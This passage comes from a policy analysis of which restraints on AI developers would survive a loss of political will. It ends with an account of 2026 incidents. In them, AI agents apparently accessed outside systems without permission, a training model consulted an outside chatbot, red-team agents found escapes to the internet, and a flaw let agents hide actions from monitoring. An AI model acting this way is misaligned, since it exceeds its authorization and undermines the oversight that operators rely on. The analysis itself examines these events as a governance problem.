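He roughly estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums had not reached Level 0. He thinks that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. The US Congress is further along. About 40 members, or 7 percent, have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people can), but he counts only about three at Level 3.

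These estimates rest largely on Segerie's own meetings. He tried to measure awareness more systematically by searching 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, and found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader then checked the submissions with an AI model and found that 108, about 7 percent, raised loss of control or similar worries in other words. Segerie agreed that his search had been too narrow, but said that only about ten submissions discussed outcomes as bad as extinction.

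To show what political will could achieve, he cites estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent with roughly today's level of effort and 7 percent under a strong, enforced international agreement, though he has since raised the second figure to 19 percent. These estimates are guesses, but if they are even roughly right, no lawsuit or insurance policy could reduce the risk as much as that agreement.

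Segerie is right about the more ambitious substitutes, because strict liability for AI developers, compulsory insurance and a state ban on dangerous releases all need a legislature to pass them. Enforcing existing rules also takes political will. He thinks developers who plainly break the EU's AI Act could easily face no meaningful penalties.

But a patient can sue for negligence, and a hospital can demand test results in a contract, without persuading any politician. Segerie also thinks a catastrophe may be only a few years away, but his account of persuasion suggests that political will builds slowly. He cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, which are roughly the best method known, shifted attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations. If he is right about both, developers will release many agents before his campaign succeeds, and something other than regulation will have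 to restrain them.

He doesn't think waiting for a disaster will help. He argues that people recognize a warning only if they already believe that such an event would show AI is dangerous and can see what to do next. He published this shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. By December the attack had led to a state lawsuit and questions from Brussels, but no federal law. This fits his prediction, although five months is a short time for Congress to pass a law.

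### Do policymakers lack information or a reason to act?

In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, an essay from early 2025, Leicht doubts that more briefings would help, at least in the countries that matter most for AI. In 2023 politicians knew they didn't understand AI and were glad to hear from experts. Rishi Sunak's meetings with safety advocates led to the Bletchley summit and Britain's testing institute. By 2025 politicians thought they understood AI, and their aides could quickly look up which side an expert had taken on California's SB 1047.

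In Leicht's view, safety advocates lacked political leverage. Voters told pollsters they liked safety rules but did not rank them among their priorities. Republicans associated AI safety with Democrats, while Democrats hadn't made it part of their platform. Cheap, obscure measures can sometimes pass with votes from both parties, but many AI safety rules were too costly for that.

Segerie works mainly in Europe and at international bodies, and says he knows the United States less well. Policymakers in Europe and at those bodies may still lack basic information, while American ones mostly lack a reason to act. Congress will provide a test. The number of members who publicly discuss loss of control or general AI has doubled about every five and a half months. If that continued, a majority would be discussing them by about October 2027. If Congress still passed nothing, Segerie would have good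 reason to accept that a lack of information was not the main obstacle. If Congress passed serious rules without much pressure from voters, Leicht would have reason to rate briefings more highly.

### What voters say and what legislatures pass

Most Americans tell pollsters they want more regulation of AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66 percent wanted more in October, up six points since December 2025, including majorities of Democrats and Republicans. Only 12 percent wanted less. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey, 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI (MediaPost, *Poll*, 2026). In an AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing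 too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

Congress has created no such agency, and California and New York weakened their frontier laws before passing them.

Leicht's explanation for this gap still looks mostly right. Voters give AI a higher priority than before, but Navigator Research found that it still ranks behind inflation and the economy. Few people think either party handles AI better, so a politician who ignores it doesn't obviously lose votes to the other side. Voters also want things that conflict. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. They favored slowing AI down but not stopping it, so a legislator can cite the same poll for or against a strict rule.

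Interest in AI has risen considerably since Leicht's 2025 essay, but he thinks that brings a different problem. In *Seductive Salience* (April 2026), he argues that when AI becomes a major political issue, policy follows whatever voters are already angry about. The November exit poll fits this argument, since it covered data centers but not agents. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, fits it too. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

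Leicht adds that broad anger is more useful for blocking laws than for writing them. The coalition that defeated the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws included Nashville artists and people afraid of human extinction. They all opposed the moratorium but didn't agree on what to pass instead. If he is right, public pressure will protect existing state laws more reliably than it produces good new ones. It would be strong evidence against him if a Congress elected partly because of anger about data centers passed a precise, workable federal law on agents.

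Advocates who want to rebuild political will disagree about how. Segerie wants them to speak bluntly about catastrophe and to support existing rules, such as the EU's code of practice and some state laws. In a 2025 essay, Leicht warned against fighting for state bills or joining environmentalists against data centers, because opponents would then blame safety advocates for every flaw in the result. So far the state laws have not done the damage he feared. Legislators from both parties defended them in 2026, and those on frontier AI were modest enough to give opponents little to attack.

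### Should a brake outlast its support?

Restraints that are hard to remove could stay in place even after voters elect a government that promises to get useful agents to the public faster. Supporters of that government could reasonably complain that their votes had changed nothing. Today's polls suggest that voters favor restraints, but opinion could change if a restraint visibly delayed a new medicine or helped China take the lead.

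The usual reply is that many durable restraints are themselves democratic choices. Elected officials could repeal them but haven't, which is different from having no power to repeal them. Legislatures can rewrite tort law, and Congress can displace state AI laws whenever it has the votes. When senators rejected the moratorium, they chose to leave the states free to act.

This works well for general negligence law and less well for other restraints. Americans can't vote out the European Commission, although a company can avoid its rules by staying out of Europe. Californian legislators can affect which agents people in Texas can use. In the Senate, 41 members can usually block a repeal that the other 59 support, but they can also block a safety law. The rule therefore helps preserve the lack of regulation that most voters say they don't want.

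The democratic objection does not apply to any restraint that an ordinary vote can remove. Supporters of durable restraints would have reason to worry if voters clearly rejected one after a proper debate but could not remove it for years.

Leicht's proposal has a version of this problem. He would keep rules for frontier models out of public debate for now, because he thinks compromise is easier when few people are watching. He is uneasy about delaying the public's say, but answers that elected officials are entitled to try to solve a problem during their term and let voters judge the result. This fairly describes representative government, but it is less convincing if the plan depends on campaign donors steering politicians away from the subject, which he also suggests.

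### Rules that lock in mistakes

Early rules may also be wrong and hard to change. Leicht's *A Moving Target* (July 2025) uses the EU's AI Act as its example. Lawmakers first aimed the Act at finished AI systems, but developers moved to general-purpose models. Lawmakers then added rules based on a threshold for the computing power used in training. After that, developers began getting better results by letting models use more computing power while working on a task, which the threshold doesn't measure.

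Leicht concludes that nobody knows enough to write comprehensive rules yet. He supports narrower measures that don't depend on how the technology develops, such as reporting duties, whistleblower protection and outside testing. Dean Ball, who proposed the liability shield for certified developers, is more skeptical of regulation. According to Segerie, Ball takes superintelligence fairly seriously but considers the American government so incompetent and self-serving that light regulation is safer.

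Safety advocates answer that a newly elected Congress can repeal a bad rule but can't reverse a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unnecessary rule costs the economy $20 billion a year and Congress takes five years to repeal it, for a total of $100 billion. Suppose also that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and that the rule would halve the chance of one during those five years. If the chance without the rule is 10 percent, the rule prevents $5 trillion of expected loss. The rule is worth its cost as long as that chance is above 0.2 percent.

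The fear of a slow repeal doesn't justify rejecting the rule unless catastrophe is very unlikely. Ball's doubts about government are a better argument against it. If officials wrote the rule so badly that it removed only 1 percent of the danger instead of half, its benefits would only equal its harms at a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The rule could even add to the danger. Leicht fears that heavy-handed rules would push developers to use their most powerful agents inside the company, where the public has less influence over them. Delay can also do permanent harm, for example to patients who die waiting for a treatment.

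Segerie thinks he and Ball disagree mainly about the probability of disaster. Given these numbers, evidence about whether governments can run a competent testing program should matter to them as much as evidence about that probability. For example, Ball's case would be weaker if the EU's AI Office built a record of useful inspections rather than pointless paperwork.

### Expiry dates and review clauses

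A legislature that isn't sure about a rule can add a sunset clause, which ends the rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Or it can add a review clause, which leaves the rule in force but requires somebody to reconsider it by a set date.

Expiry dates limit lock-in, but they also cause restraints to lapse when political will is low. Suppose a law expires every three years and has a 60 percent chance of renewal each time. The chance that it survives three renewals is about 22 percent. Opponents of a permanent law have to win a vote to repeal it, but they can end an expiring law just by blocking its renewal. The Price-Anderson Act has survived many renewals, but it had the support of the nuclear industry, and an AI safety rule might not have similar support from the AI industry.

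Review clauses avoid this problem but are easy to ignore. An agency can report that a threshold is out of date, and the legislature can still leave it unchanged. Under a better design, the basic duty (for example, to test agents for dangerous behavior before release) would be permanent, and only the technical details would expire. An agency could then replace an outdated test without a new statute, as Winter and Bullock suggest for legal definitions. So that neglect by the agency doesn't leave the duty without a test, the law could keep each old test in force until the agency adopts a new one, though this would bring back some lock-in, but only of tests.

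Leicht also considers a rule that takes effect only when AI reaches some measured level of ability, but he doubts it would work. Companies wouldn't know when a vague trigger applied, and developers would have a reason to make their models look less capable than they are if the trigger were precise. Politicians also get little credit for a law that does nothing at first.

People who fear lock-in should also want federal preemption to expire, but the FRONTIER Act sets no expiry date for it. Leicht opposed the 2025 moratorium partly because governments might need to act on AI urgently at any time.

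### Regulators nobody elected

Voters never chose insurers or standards bodies, which is a different democratic problem. CSIS admits some discomfort about leaving public safety to companies that don't have to consider the public interest except where it affects their own losses. State insurance regulators check that insurers are solvent and treat customers fairly, but generally don't tell them which risks to cover. Hadfield and Clark make a similar complaint about standards bodies.

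CSIS replies that the realistic alternative is often no rule or an obsolete one. Congress debated cybersecurity for decades but passed laws only for narrow areas such as health records and banking, while insurers decided much of what other companies did. So private rules can fill a gap, but Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence suggests that the cyber insurers mostly didn't fill it well.

Voters may mind private oversight less than its critics expect. Navigator Research found that the people Americans trust most to regulate AI are independent experts outside both government and the industry. Insurers with money at stake and auditors paid by developers don't quite fit that description, though.

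Governments could make private regulators more accountable by licensing them in the way Hadfield and Clark propose. Critics of private governance should find licensed regulators much easier to accept, particularly if the public could also see the results of inspections. But licensing requires officials who care enough to use their powers, and when they lose interest, private regulators become both more important and less accountable.

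## Which mechanisms would fail together

A developer facing several weak restraints may still be cautious, because it can't count on all of them lapsing at once. Lawsuits can still deter it after its insurer has pulled out, and European rules can still bind it after American ones have gone. But having several restraints helps much less if one vote in Congress could remove most of them. The risk that they fail together depends on why some policies survive after their sponsors lose power, and on how each restraint relies on the others.

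### Why some policies outlast their sponsors

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to major American reforms, including airline deregulation, emissions trading and tax reform, after Congress passed them. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman 2008) describes them as reforms for the general public that lacked support from powerful interest groups. AI safety rules are in a similar position, so Patashnik's cases are a better guide to their future than a popular benefit like Social Security.

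He argues that the fight continues after a law passes. The majority that passed it eventually loses power, and its opponents regroup. In a 2021 interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, he said that policies last longer when they create supporters with a stake in them, lead companies to make investments that are hard to reverse, and weaken or divide their opponents.

Political scientists call this policy feedback. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Paul Pierson, 1993) identified two ways it works. A policy gives people resources and incentives, and it gives them information that affects how they see their interests. American retirees, for example, receive Social Security payments, know where the money comes from, and vote against politicians who threaten it.

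Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, compare a reform that lasted with one that eroded. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had protected them from competition. An airline that wanted the old protection back had no agency to ask for it. The 1986 tax reform closed many loopholes but left the procedure for writing tax bills unchanged, so lobbyists went back to the same committees and won new loopholes.

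New programs are the most vulnerable. According to research Patashnik cites, a federal spending program has about a 1 percent chance of being terminated in each of its first ten years, and a 4 to 5 percent chance of being changed or terminated. If those rates stayed constant, about 10 percent of programs would end within ten years, while 34 to 40 percent would end or change. Dilution is therefore a much more common danger than repeal. AI rules may be less durable than these programs, since they mostly impose costs and don't hand out money.

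Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead examined 111 major federal repeals between 1877 and 2012 and found that a law's risk of repeal rises for about ten years, then drops sharply, according to Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020). Laws that one party passes alone are at greater risk than bipartisan laws that pass with the same number of votes. If state laws follow the same pattern, the risk of repeal for California's SB 53 will keep rising until about 2035.

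*How long do policy changes matter*, a summary of research mainly on state referendums, gives a simpler explanation of why policies last, which is that people stop paying attention to the issue once a vote is over. The research found no evidence that policies change people's minds or create their own support.

This would be a reason for optimism about obscure brakes such as tort law, which few voters think about. But a developer that could be fined a billion euros will not forget the rule that allows the fine. Patashnik points out that interest groups, unlike most voters, study the details of policies that cost them money. So even if voters lose interest in a brake, its opponents probably won't, and the brake will need organized defenders.

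### Who would defend each brake

Patashnik thinks a policy is likely to run into trouble if it spreads its benefits thinly over many people and imposes large, immediate losses on a few. A rule that delays the release of an AI agent does both. Its benefits are also hard to see, since patients won't know that a safety test helped them by keeping an agent out of their hospital's network.

The best defenders of a restraint may be people who earn money or authority from it. Patashnik and Zelizer note that when a reform with thinly spread benefits does build support, this is sometimes because it pays service providers, who then want to keep it.

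Tort law has the strongest group of this kind. American plaintiffs' lawyers commonly take a share of what their clients win, so a broad limit on lawsuits would reduce their income in every state. They would lose less from immunity for AI developers alone, but they have reason to fear that other industries would ask for the same. State attorneys general would also lose cases and publicity. Democrats won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November, according to Lau and colleagues. Iowa's new attorney general will inherit the state's suit against OpenAI, an early test of whether such suits survive a change of party.

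State frontier laws give power to state politicians, who have shown they will defend it. Broadband Breakfast reports that the 203 legislators who opposed a federal freeze warned that technology companies would "weaponize such a provision in court." The freeze would take away legislators' authority over AI whether or not they had passed any laws on it.

Insurance and auditing have fewer defenders. Specialist insurers such as AIUC would lose most of their business if developers no longer needed cover, but many ordinary insurers are already trying to avoid AI. California's auditing industry barely exists, because the state has until 2028 to say which verifiers qualify. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, had a similar problem because many of its main benefits began about four years after it passed, while its opponents could attack the costs immediately. The act survived,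 but Congress later repealed several parts that economists had expected to control costs.

The European Commission would lose standing if the EU abandoned the AI Act, and companies that build products on American models would lose information about those models' risks. But European companies also lobbied for delays, so business there is not a dependable defender of the Act.

Government testing institutes are easier to close. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, they ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's own technology think tank, even though legislators were its main users. Some frontier developers support America's CAISI, which helps, but an office that relies for political support on the companies it tests may hesitate to embarrass them.

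A rule can also gain support inside the industry if it costs some companies less than their competitors. Patashnik gives the example of limits on methane leaks, which oil and gas companies with few leaks might support. A developer that already pays for thorough outside audits would benefit if its competitors had to pay for them too. It would be a valuable ally for an audit law, though probably only until somebody proposed stricter audits than its own.

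### Which legal forms have lasted

A rule's legal form may also affect how long it lasts. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) examines rules for governments' own use of AI. It separates disclosure, such as a list of the systems an agency uses, from recourse, which lets a person learn that AI influenced a decision, challenge the decision and have it corrected. It concludes that disclosure created by executive order persisted across administrations, but that recourse created by the executive was easy to revoke. It also concludes that recourse took longer to create by statute but was then durable.

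In the United States, an executive order in December 2020 told federal agencies to list their uses of AI. The lists survived two changes of president. In 2024, a White House memo added duties to notify people affected by AI, let them opt out, and offer them human review and appeal. The memo that replaced it in April 2025 kept appeal and human oversight but dropped notice and the right to opt out.

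Canada's protections against automated government decisions come from a directive of the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, and the executive can amend the directive without Parliament. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have put AI rules into statute, but it lapsed in January 2025. The EU put recourse in a statute but later postponed the statute's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027.

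These cases give only partial support to the conclusion that a rule's form decides how long it lasts. Congress wrote the federal lists into a statute in 2022, so by the time Trump returned to office they no longer rested on the executive order alone. Some recourse created by the executive also survived. Canada's bill shows that legislation can be slow, but a bill that never passed can't show that statutes are durable. The EU postponed its duties before they had applied to anyone, and Colorado replaced its AI Act before it took effect. (Colorado's replacement does give consumers notice, correction and human review, which the attorney general enforces.)

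The comparison is also a short passage in a study of a different subject. Gaikwad and colleagues' main evidence is nine interviews with members of North Carolina's AI council and 49 documents from 19 states, including 31 documents from North Carolina. None of this evidence measures how long rules for private developers last.

Disclosure requirements may last because they are so little burden that nobody bothers to remove them. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people affected by AI, but the document containing this instruction creates no enforceable right, so those people can do little if an agency fails to notify them. California and New York also kept disclosure requirements in their frontier AI laws, while New York dropped its ban on unreasonably dangerous releases.

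Even a rule that stays in force may not be carried out. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review that could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements. They also suggest that disclosure could make stronger rules less likely if legislators see a public list of AI systems and assume the problem is under control. They haven't tested this, but the dated milestones in North Carolina's plan could be used to do so. The worry will look more justified if officials cite the plan or its public list as proof that people are protected, or as a reason to wait, when those dates arrive.

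A durable rule can also help a government that the people who wrote it would have opposed. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models governments that use AI to make administrative decisions and adopt standard checks and records to make violations easier to catch. A later government inherits those checks, learns what passes them, and can pursue abusive goals without openly breaking a rule. In the model, more standardization at first reduces abuse but can later increase it.

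This is a theoretical result about officials, with no data on how often it happens. But a lasting power to halt unsafe agents would carry the same risk of abuse that Winter and Bullock saw in the Anthropic dispute, so its supporters should ask whether they would still want it if their opponents held it.

### Which brakes depend on one another

Tort law supports several of the other restraints. A developer with immunity from lawsuits would have much less reason to buy liability insurance. Courts and liability insurers would also stop holding it to technical standards, so enforcement would be left mainly to customers.

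The other mechanisms also strengthen tort law, because plaintiffs can use published safety frameworks and audit reports as evidence. If those disclosures stopped, people could still sue but would find it harder to prove negligence.

Congress could remove state safety rules and state tort claims with the same words, because courts can treat an award of damages as regulation. An analysis from the Senate Commerce Committee criticized one proposed ban on states "regulating" AI for this reason, arguing that it would also block wrongful-death and product liability suits, even over easily avoidable harm.

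A few words in a statute can decide whether meeting a federal standard also shields a manufacturer from lawsuits. Under the federal vehicle safety law, meeting a standard "does not exempt" a manufacturer from common-law liability. Representative Brian Mast, in *Amendment Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida*, proposed changing this so that it does. A manufacturer that met the federal minimum could then escape suits claiming that it should have done more. The existing clause does not protect every suit either. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a federal rule on airbags and other restraints blocked a negligence suit despite the clause.

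The FRONTIER Act would do less damage than a general ban, because its savings clauses keep laws that apply to everyone, and Trahan's revision would also keep stricter state rules. But Congress could change the wording late in negotiations. Ragusa and Birkhead's findings suggest that support from both parties would make a bad preemption law harder to repeal, just as it would a good safety law.

However, the loss of one restraint can lead people to strengthen another. Keith reports that Fiefia, the Utah legislator, said states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in the same year that Colorado weakened its own. Restraints that compensate for one another are less likely to lapse together than if they were independent. Federal preemption is especially harmful because it stops the states from compensating.

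Some shared causes of failure are not political. Courts, insurers, auditors and regulators all need to know what an agent did, so they all work badly if its developer keeps poor records. If an agent behaves well whenever someone tests it, an insurer, an auditor and a government institute could all approve it. Three approvals based on similar tests would then provide little more evidence of safety than one. A lawsuit could still follow the first accident if the accident is small enough that someone can still sue and the developer can still pay.

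### How one statute changes the odds

Suppose that tort law, insurance, state law and foreign law each have a 50 percent chance of lapsing over the next ten years. These are invented numbers, and "lapsing" here means that the brake stops restraining developers, even if it survives on paper. If the four lapse independently, the chance that all of them do is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6 percent

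Now suppose there is a 30 percent chance that Congress passes a statute removing tort law, insurance and state law together. For a fair comparison, each restraint must still have a 50 percent chance of lapsing overall.

The statute accounts for 30 of those 50 percentage points, so other causes have to account for the remaining 20. They can make a difference only in the 70 percent of cases in which Congress doesn't pass the statute. In those cases, the chance that a given brake lapses is:

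0.20 ÷ 0.70 = 0.286, or about 29 percent

Tort law, insurance and state law can now all lapse in two ways. Congress may pass the statute, which has a probability of 0.30. Alternatively, Congress may not pass it and all three may lapse separately, which has a probability of 0.70 × 0.286³, or about 0.016. The probability that all three lapse is therefore about 0.316.

Foreign law still has its own, independent 50 percent chance of lapsing. The chance that all four brakes lapse is therefore:

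0.316 × 0.5 = 0.158, or about 16 percent

The chance of losing all four restraints is about two and a half times as high as before, although no individual restraint is more likely to lapse. The chance of keeping all four also rises, from about 6 percent to 13 percent. That gain doesn't make up for the added risk if a fourth restraint adds only a little protection and having none could be disastrous.

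Nearly all of the increase comes from the statute's effect on several restraints at once. If the statute removed state law but left tort law and insurance in place, it would only be one more reason for state law to lapse, and the figure would return to about 6 percent. So a clause that reliably protects tort claims could be very valuable, even to someone who cares mainly about insurance.

The example is too optimistic in two ways. First, insurance would probably lapse whenever tort law did, but the example treats the two as separate unless the statute passes. Correcting this raises the chance of losing all four mechanisms from 16 percent to about 18 percent. Second, a government that wanted to free developers from state law might also press Europe to leave them alone, but the example treats foreign law as independent of American politics. Suppose European law had an 80 percent chance of lapsing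 if the statute passed and a 37 percent chance otherwise, which keeps its overall chance of lapsing at about 50 percent. With insurance treated as in the original example, the chance of losing all four would rise to about 25 percent.

### The mechanisms compared

The table applies the same three questions to each mechanism: who can remove or weaken it, who can enforce it, and when it acts.

| Mechanism | Who can remove or weaken it | Who can enforce it | When it acts |
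|---|---|---|---|
| Tort law | Congress for the whole country; each state's courts and legislature for that state | Injured people; attorneys general in some cases | Mostly after harm, although the threat of damages can deter earlier |
| Insurance | Insurers, usually at the yearly renewal | The insurer | Before cover begins, if the developer needs cover |
| Standards and outside audits | Standards bodies and customers, often gradually | Customers, insurers and courts | Before release, if a buyer or a law insists |
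| Companies' own safety frameworks | The developer, whenever its leaders agree | The developer; California can enforce the version in force | Before release |
| State frontier laws | Each state's legislature; Congress for all of them at once | Attorneys general and, in New York, a financial regulator | Before harm, through disclosure, but without power to block a release |
| EU AI Act | The European Parliament and member states, if the Commission proposes a change | The European Commission | Before harm in some cases, but usually after release |
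| Government purchasing terms | A new administration, within months; signed contracts usually last longer | The agency that buys the agent | Before or during the agency's use |
| British and American testing institutes | Ministers or cabinet secretaries, by cutting budgets or changing priorities | Nobody, because the institutes set no binding rules | Before release, if the developer submits its model |

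American tort law and the EU AI Act share the fewest causes of failure. Congress can restrict lawsuits but can't amend the AI Act, and the EU can't give a developer immunity in an American court. An injured American can sue even if the European Commission has lost interest, and the Commission can act before anyone is injured. An American administration could try to weaken both laws, but it would need votes in Congress to restrict lawsuits and cooperation from European governments to weaken the Act. The main weakness the two laws share is that plaintiffs and the Commission both rely heavily on what the developer recorded about its agent.

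## What restrained AI developers after the agent incidents of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work on advanced agents, although no federal law required it and the White House opposed binding rules. Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes," according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). These months are the best test so far of what restrains developers when the federal government won't, but an imperfect one, because California and, from August, the European Commission could already enforce their own rules for frontier AI.

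The pauses followed incidents in which developers' agents accessed outside systems without permission, including an Australian government portal in June and Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to check its own tests. On July 30 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organizations. The two it had managed to contact had not noticed. Britain's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions in its own tests, two by an OpenAI model and the rest by Anthropic's, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

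### What OpenAI and Anthropic slowed

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then let projects restart one at a time. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for successful actions, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI announced this on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), without giving the dates of the pause. The Los Angeles Times puts it in July, and Nolan (2026) puts it in August.

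On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, had "critical" hacking abilities, and it paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

That run was for future versions of Astra. It restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. By then, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached the critical level but that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra came out on September 3, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI says it also delayed parts of Astra's own development and release, but doesn't say by how much.

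The delay cost OpenAI money. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

Anthropic halted outside organizations' hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly halted its own. It also paused training of those models in its riskier environments for several weeks. It revealed the training pause on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By then, both kinds of test and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending manual review or a better monitor.

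OpenAI's September pause was wider. On September 20 a model in training consulted an outside chatbot without permission. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). There was confusion because an automatic stop that staff expected had not happened. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was top-priority, staff took about five times that long to pause the run.

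OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. It resumed both on October 1 but did not publish its account of the restart until October 23. During the pause, it had its own agents attack the research environment. They found ways to escape to the live internet, which OpenAI says it fixed. OpenAI said publicly that it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" without its monitors detecting them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

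OpenAI itself judged that the fixes were good enough to restart training. On October 22 the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this, according to The Straits Times.

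OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. This is the clearest case of a company withholding from the public an agent it had doubts about. Most of the other steps delayed training or testing, which resumed within weeks.

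### What outside bodies did at the time

| Month | Developers | Outside bodies |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI halts risky model runs; Anthropic halts hacking tests that could reach the internet | Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June, is pending |
| August | OpenAI announces its two-week pause (18th) and restarts its largest run (28th); Anthropic reveals its training pause (31st) | The EU gains its enforcement powers (2nd) and later sends its first requests for information |
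| September | OpenAI releases Astra (3rd) and pauses training again (about the 20th); press reports that it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (28th) | A senator opens an inquiry; Florida asks for an injunction; Trump and the companies sign their accord (29th); the Federal Trade Commission's investigation becomes public (30th) |
| October | OpenAI resumes training (1st) and describes the restart (23rd) | Eight more states sue OpenAI (14th); the EU questions OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
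| November | OpenAI publishes an overview of its safeguards (18th) | Democrats win Congress; the EU sends more questions (6th); California sues over Hugging Face (16th) |

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened the Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Australian authorities also made inquiries. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies. Axios reported that the commission's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so companies may have known about the investigation well before the public did.

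The White House accord came too late to explain the August pauses. OpenAI's September pause also began more than a week before the companies signed, and it ended two days after they did. The companies may have discussed terms earlier, but they did not promise to stop training.

The companies' offer to host outside evaluators also followed the first pauses. On September 12 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators a place inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. METR and Redwood's findings suggest that such access is useful, but an evaluator who can't check the repairs still has to rely on the company's account of them.

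### Rival explanations for the pauses

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Altman explained that OpenAI had always promised to act if its models' abilities outpaced its safety work. The company's written safety framework clearly affected Astra. Once OpenAI thought the model might be at the framework's critical level, it imposed its strictest controls and stopped work that couldn't meet them.

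The framework explains the two-week pause less well. That pause followed the Hugging Face attack, in which Astra played no part. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework when it announced the pause. Anthropic's case is even harder to explain, because it stopped some of its riskier training that summer after dropping its pledge to pause in February. On August 14 it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Evidently a company can pause without having promised to, but nobody can demand a pause that it hasn't promised.

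Legal exposure is another plausible motive. OpenAI already faced many lawsuits, as well as possible penalties in California and Europe. The state suits that cite the Hugging Face attack can't have caused the pauses directly, because they came in October and November, after training had resumed, but a competent lawyer would have expected them in July.

Anthropic's disclosure is harder to explain by fear of lawsuits alone. Anthropic told two organizations about break-ins they hadn't noticed, which gave them a possible reason to sue, so a company worried only about damages might have wanted to keep quiet. But reporting duties, or the chance that someone else would reveal the break-ins later, may have made keeping quiet riskier than disclosing them.

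There is little public evidence that insurers asked for any of these restraints. OpenAI's known insurance cover was small compared with what it might owe, so a threat to withdraw it would probably have had limited effect.

Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which could have encouraged or discouraged restraint. Another break-in shortly before the sale could frighten investors, but so could a long delay to the next product. American securities law requires companies to disclose material risks to investors, so executives had to consider how the incidents would look in a prospectus.

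Meta could help test this explanation. It is already publicly traded, and it reported similar escapes during internal testing, according to Axios. If Meta slowed its training as much as OpenAI and Anthropic did, the planned share sales would look less important.

Staff pressure is a plausible restraint, but it is hard to measure. Dan Shipper, who runs the technology company Every, told Axios that researchers at the labs were worried because the problem seemed more widespread than they had first thought. Shipper doesn't work at one of the labs, so his account is secondhand. Researchers who are hard to replace can still put pressure on management just by being willing to leave.

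The July open letter is weaker evidence of such pressure than it may appear. Anthropic says some of its senior leaders signed it along with many employees, so it wasn't simply a protest by staff against management. The letter also called for more coordination on the pace of development, so someone could sign it and still oppose their own employer stopping alone. Anthropic distinguishes slowing down at one company from slowing down across the industry, which it says needs government and companies to work together.

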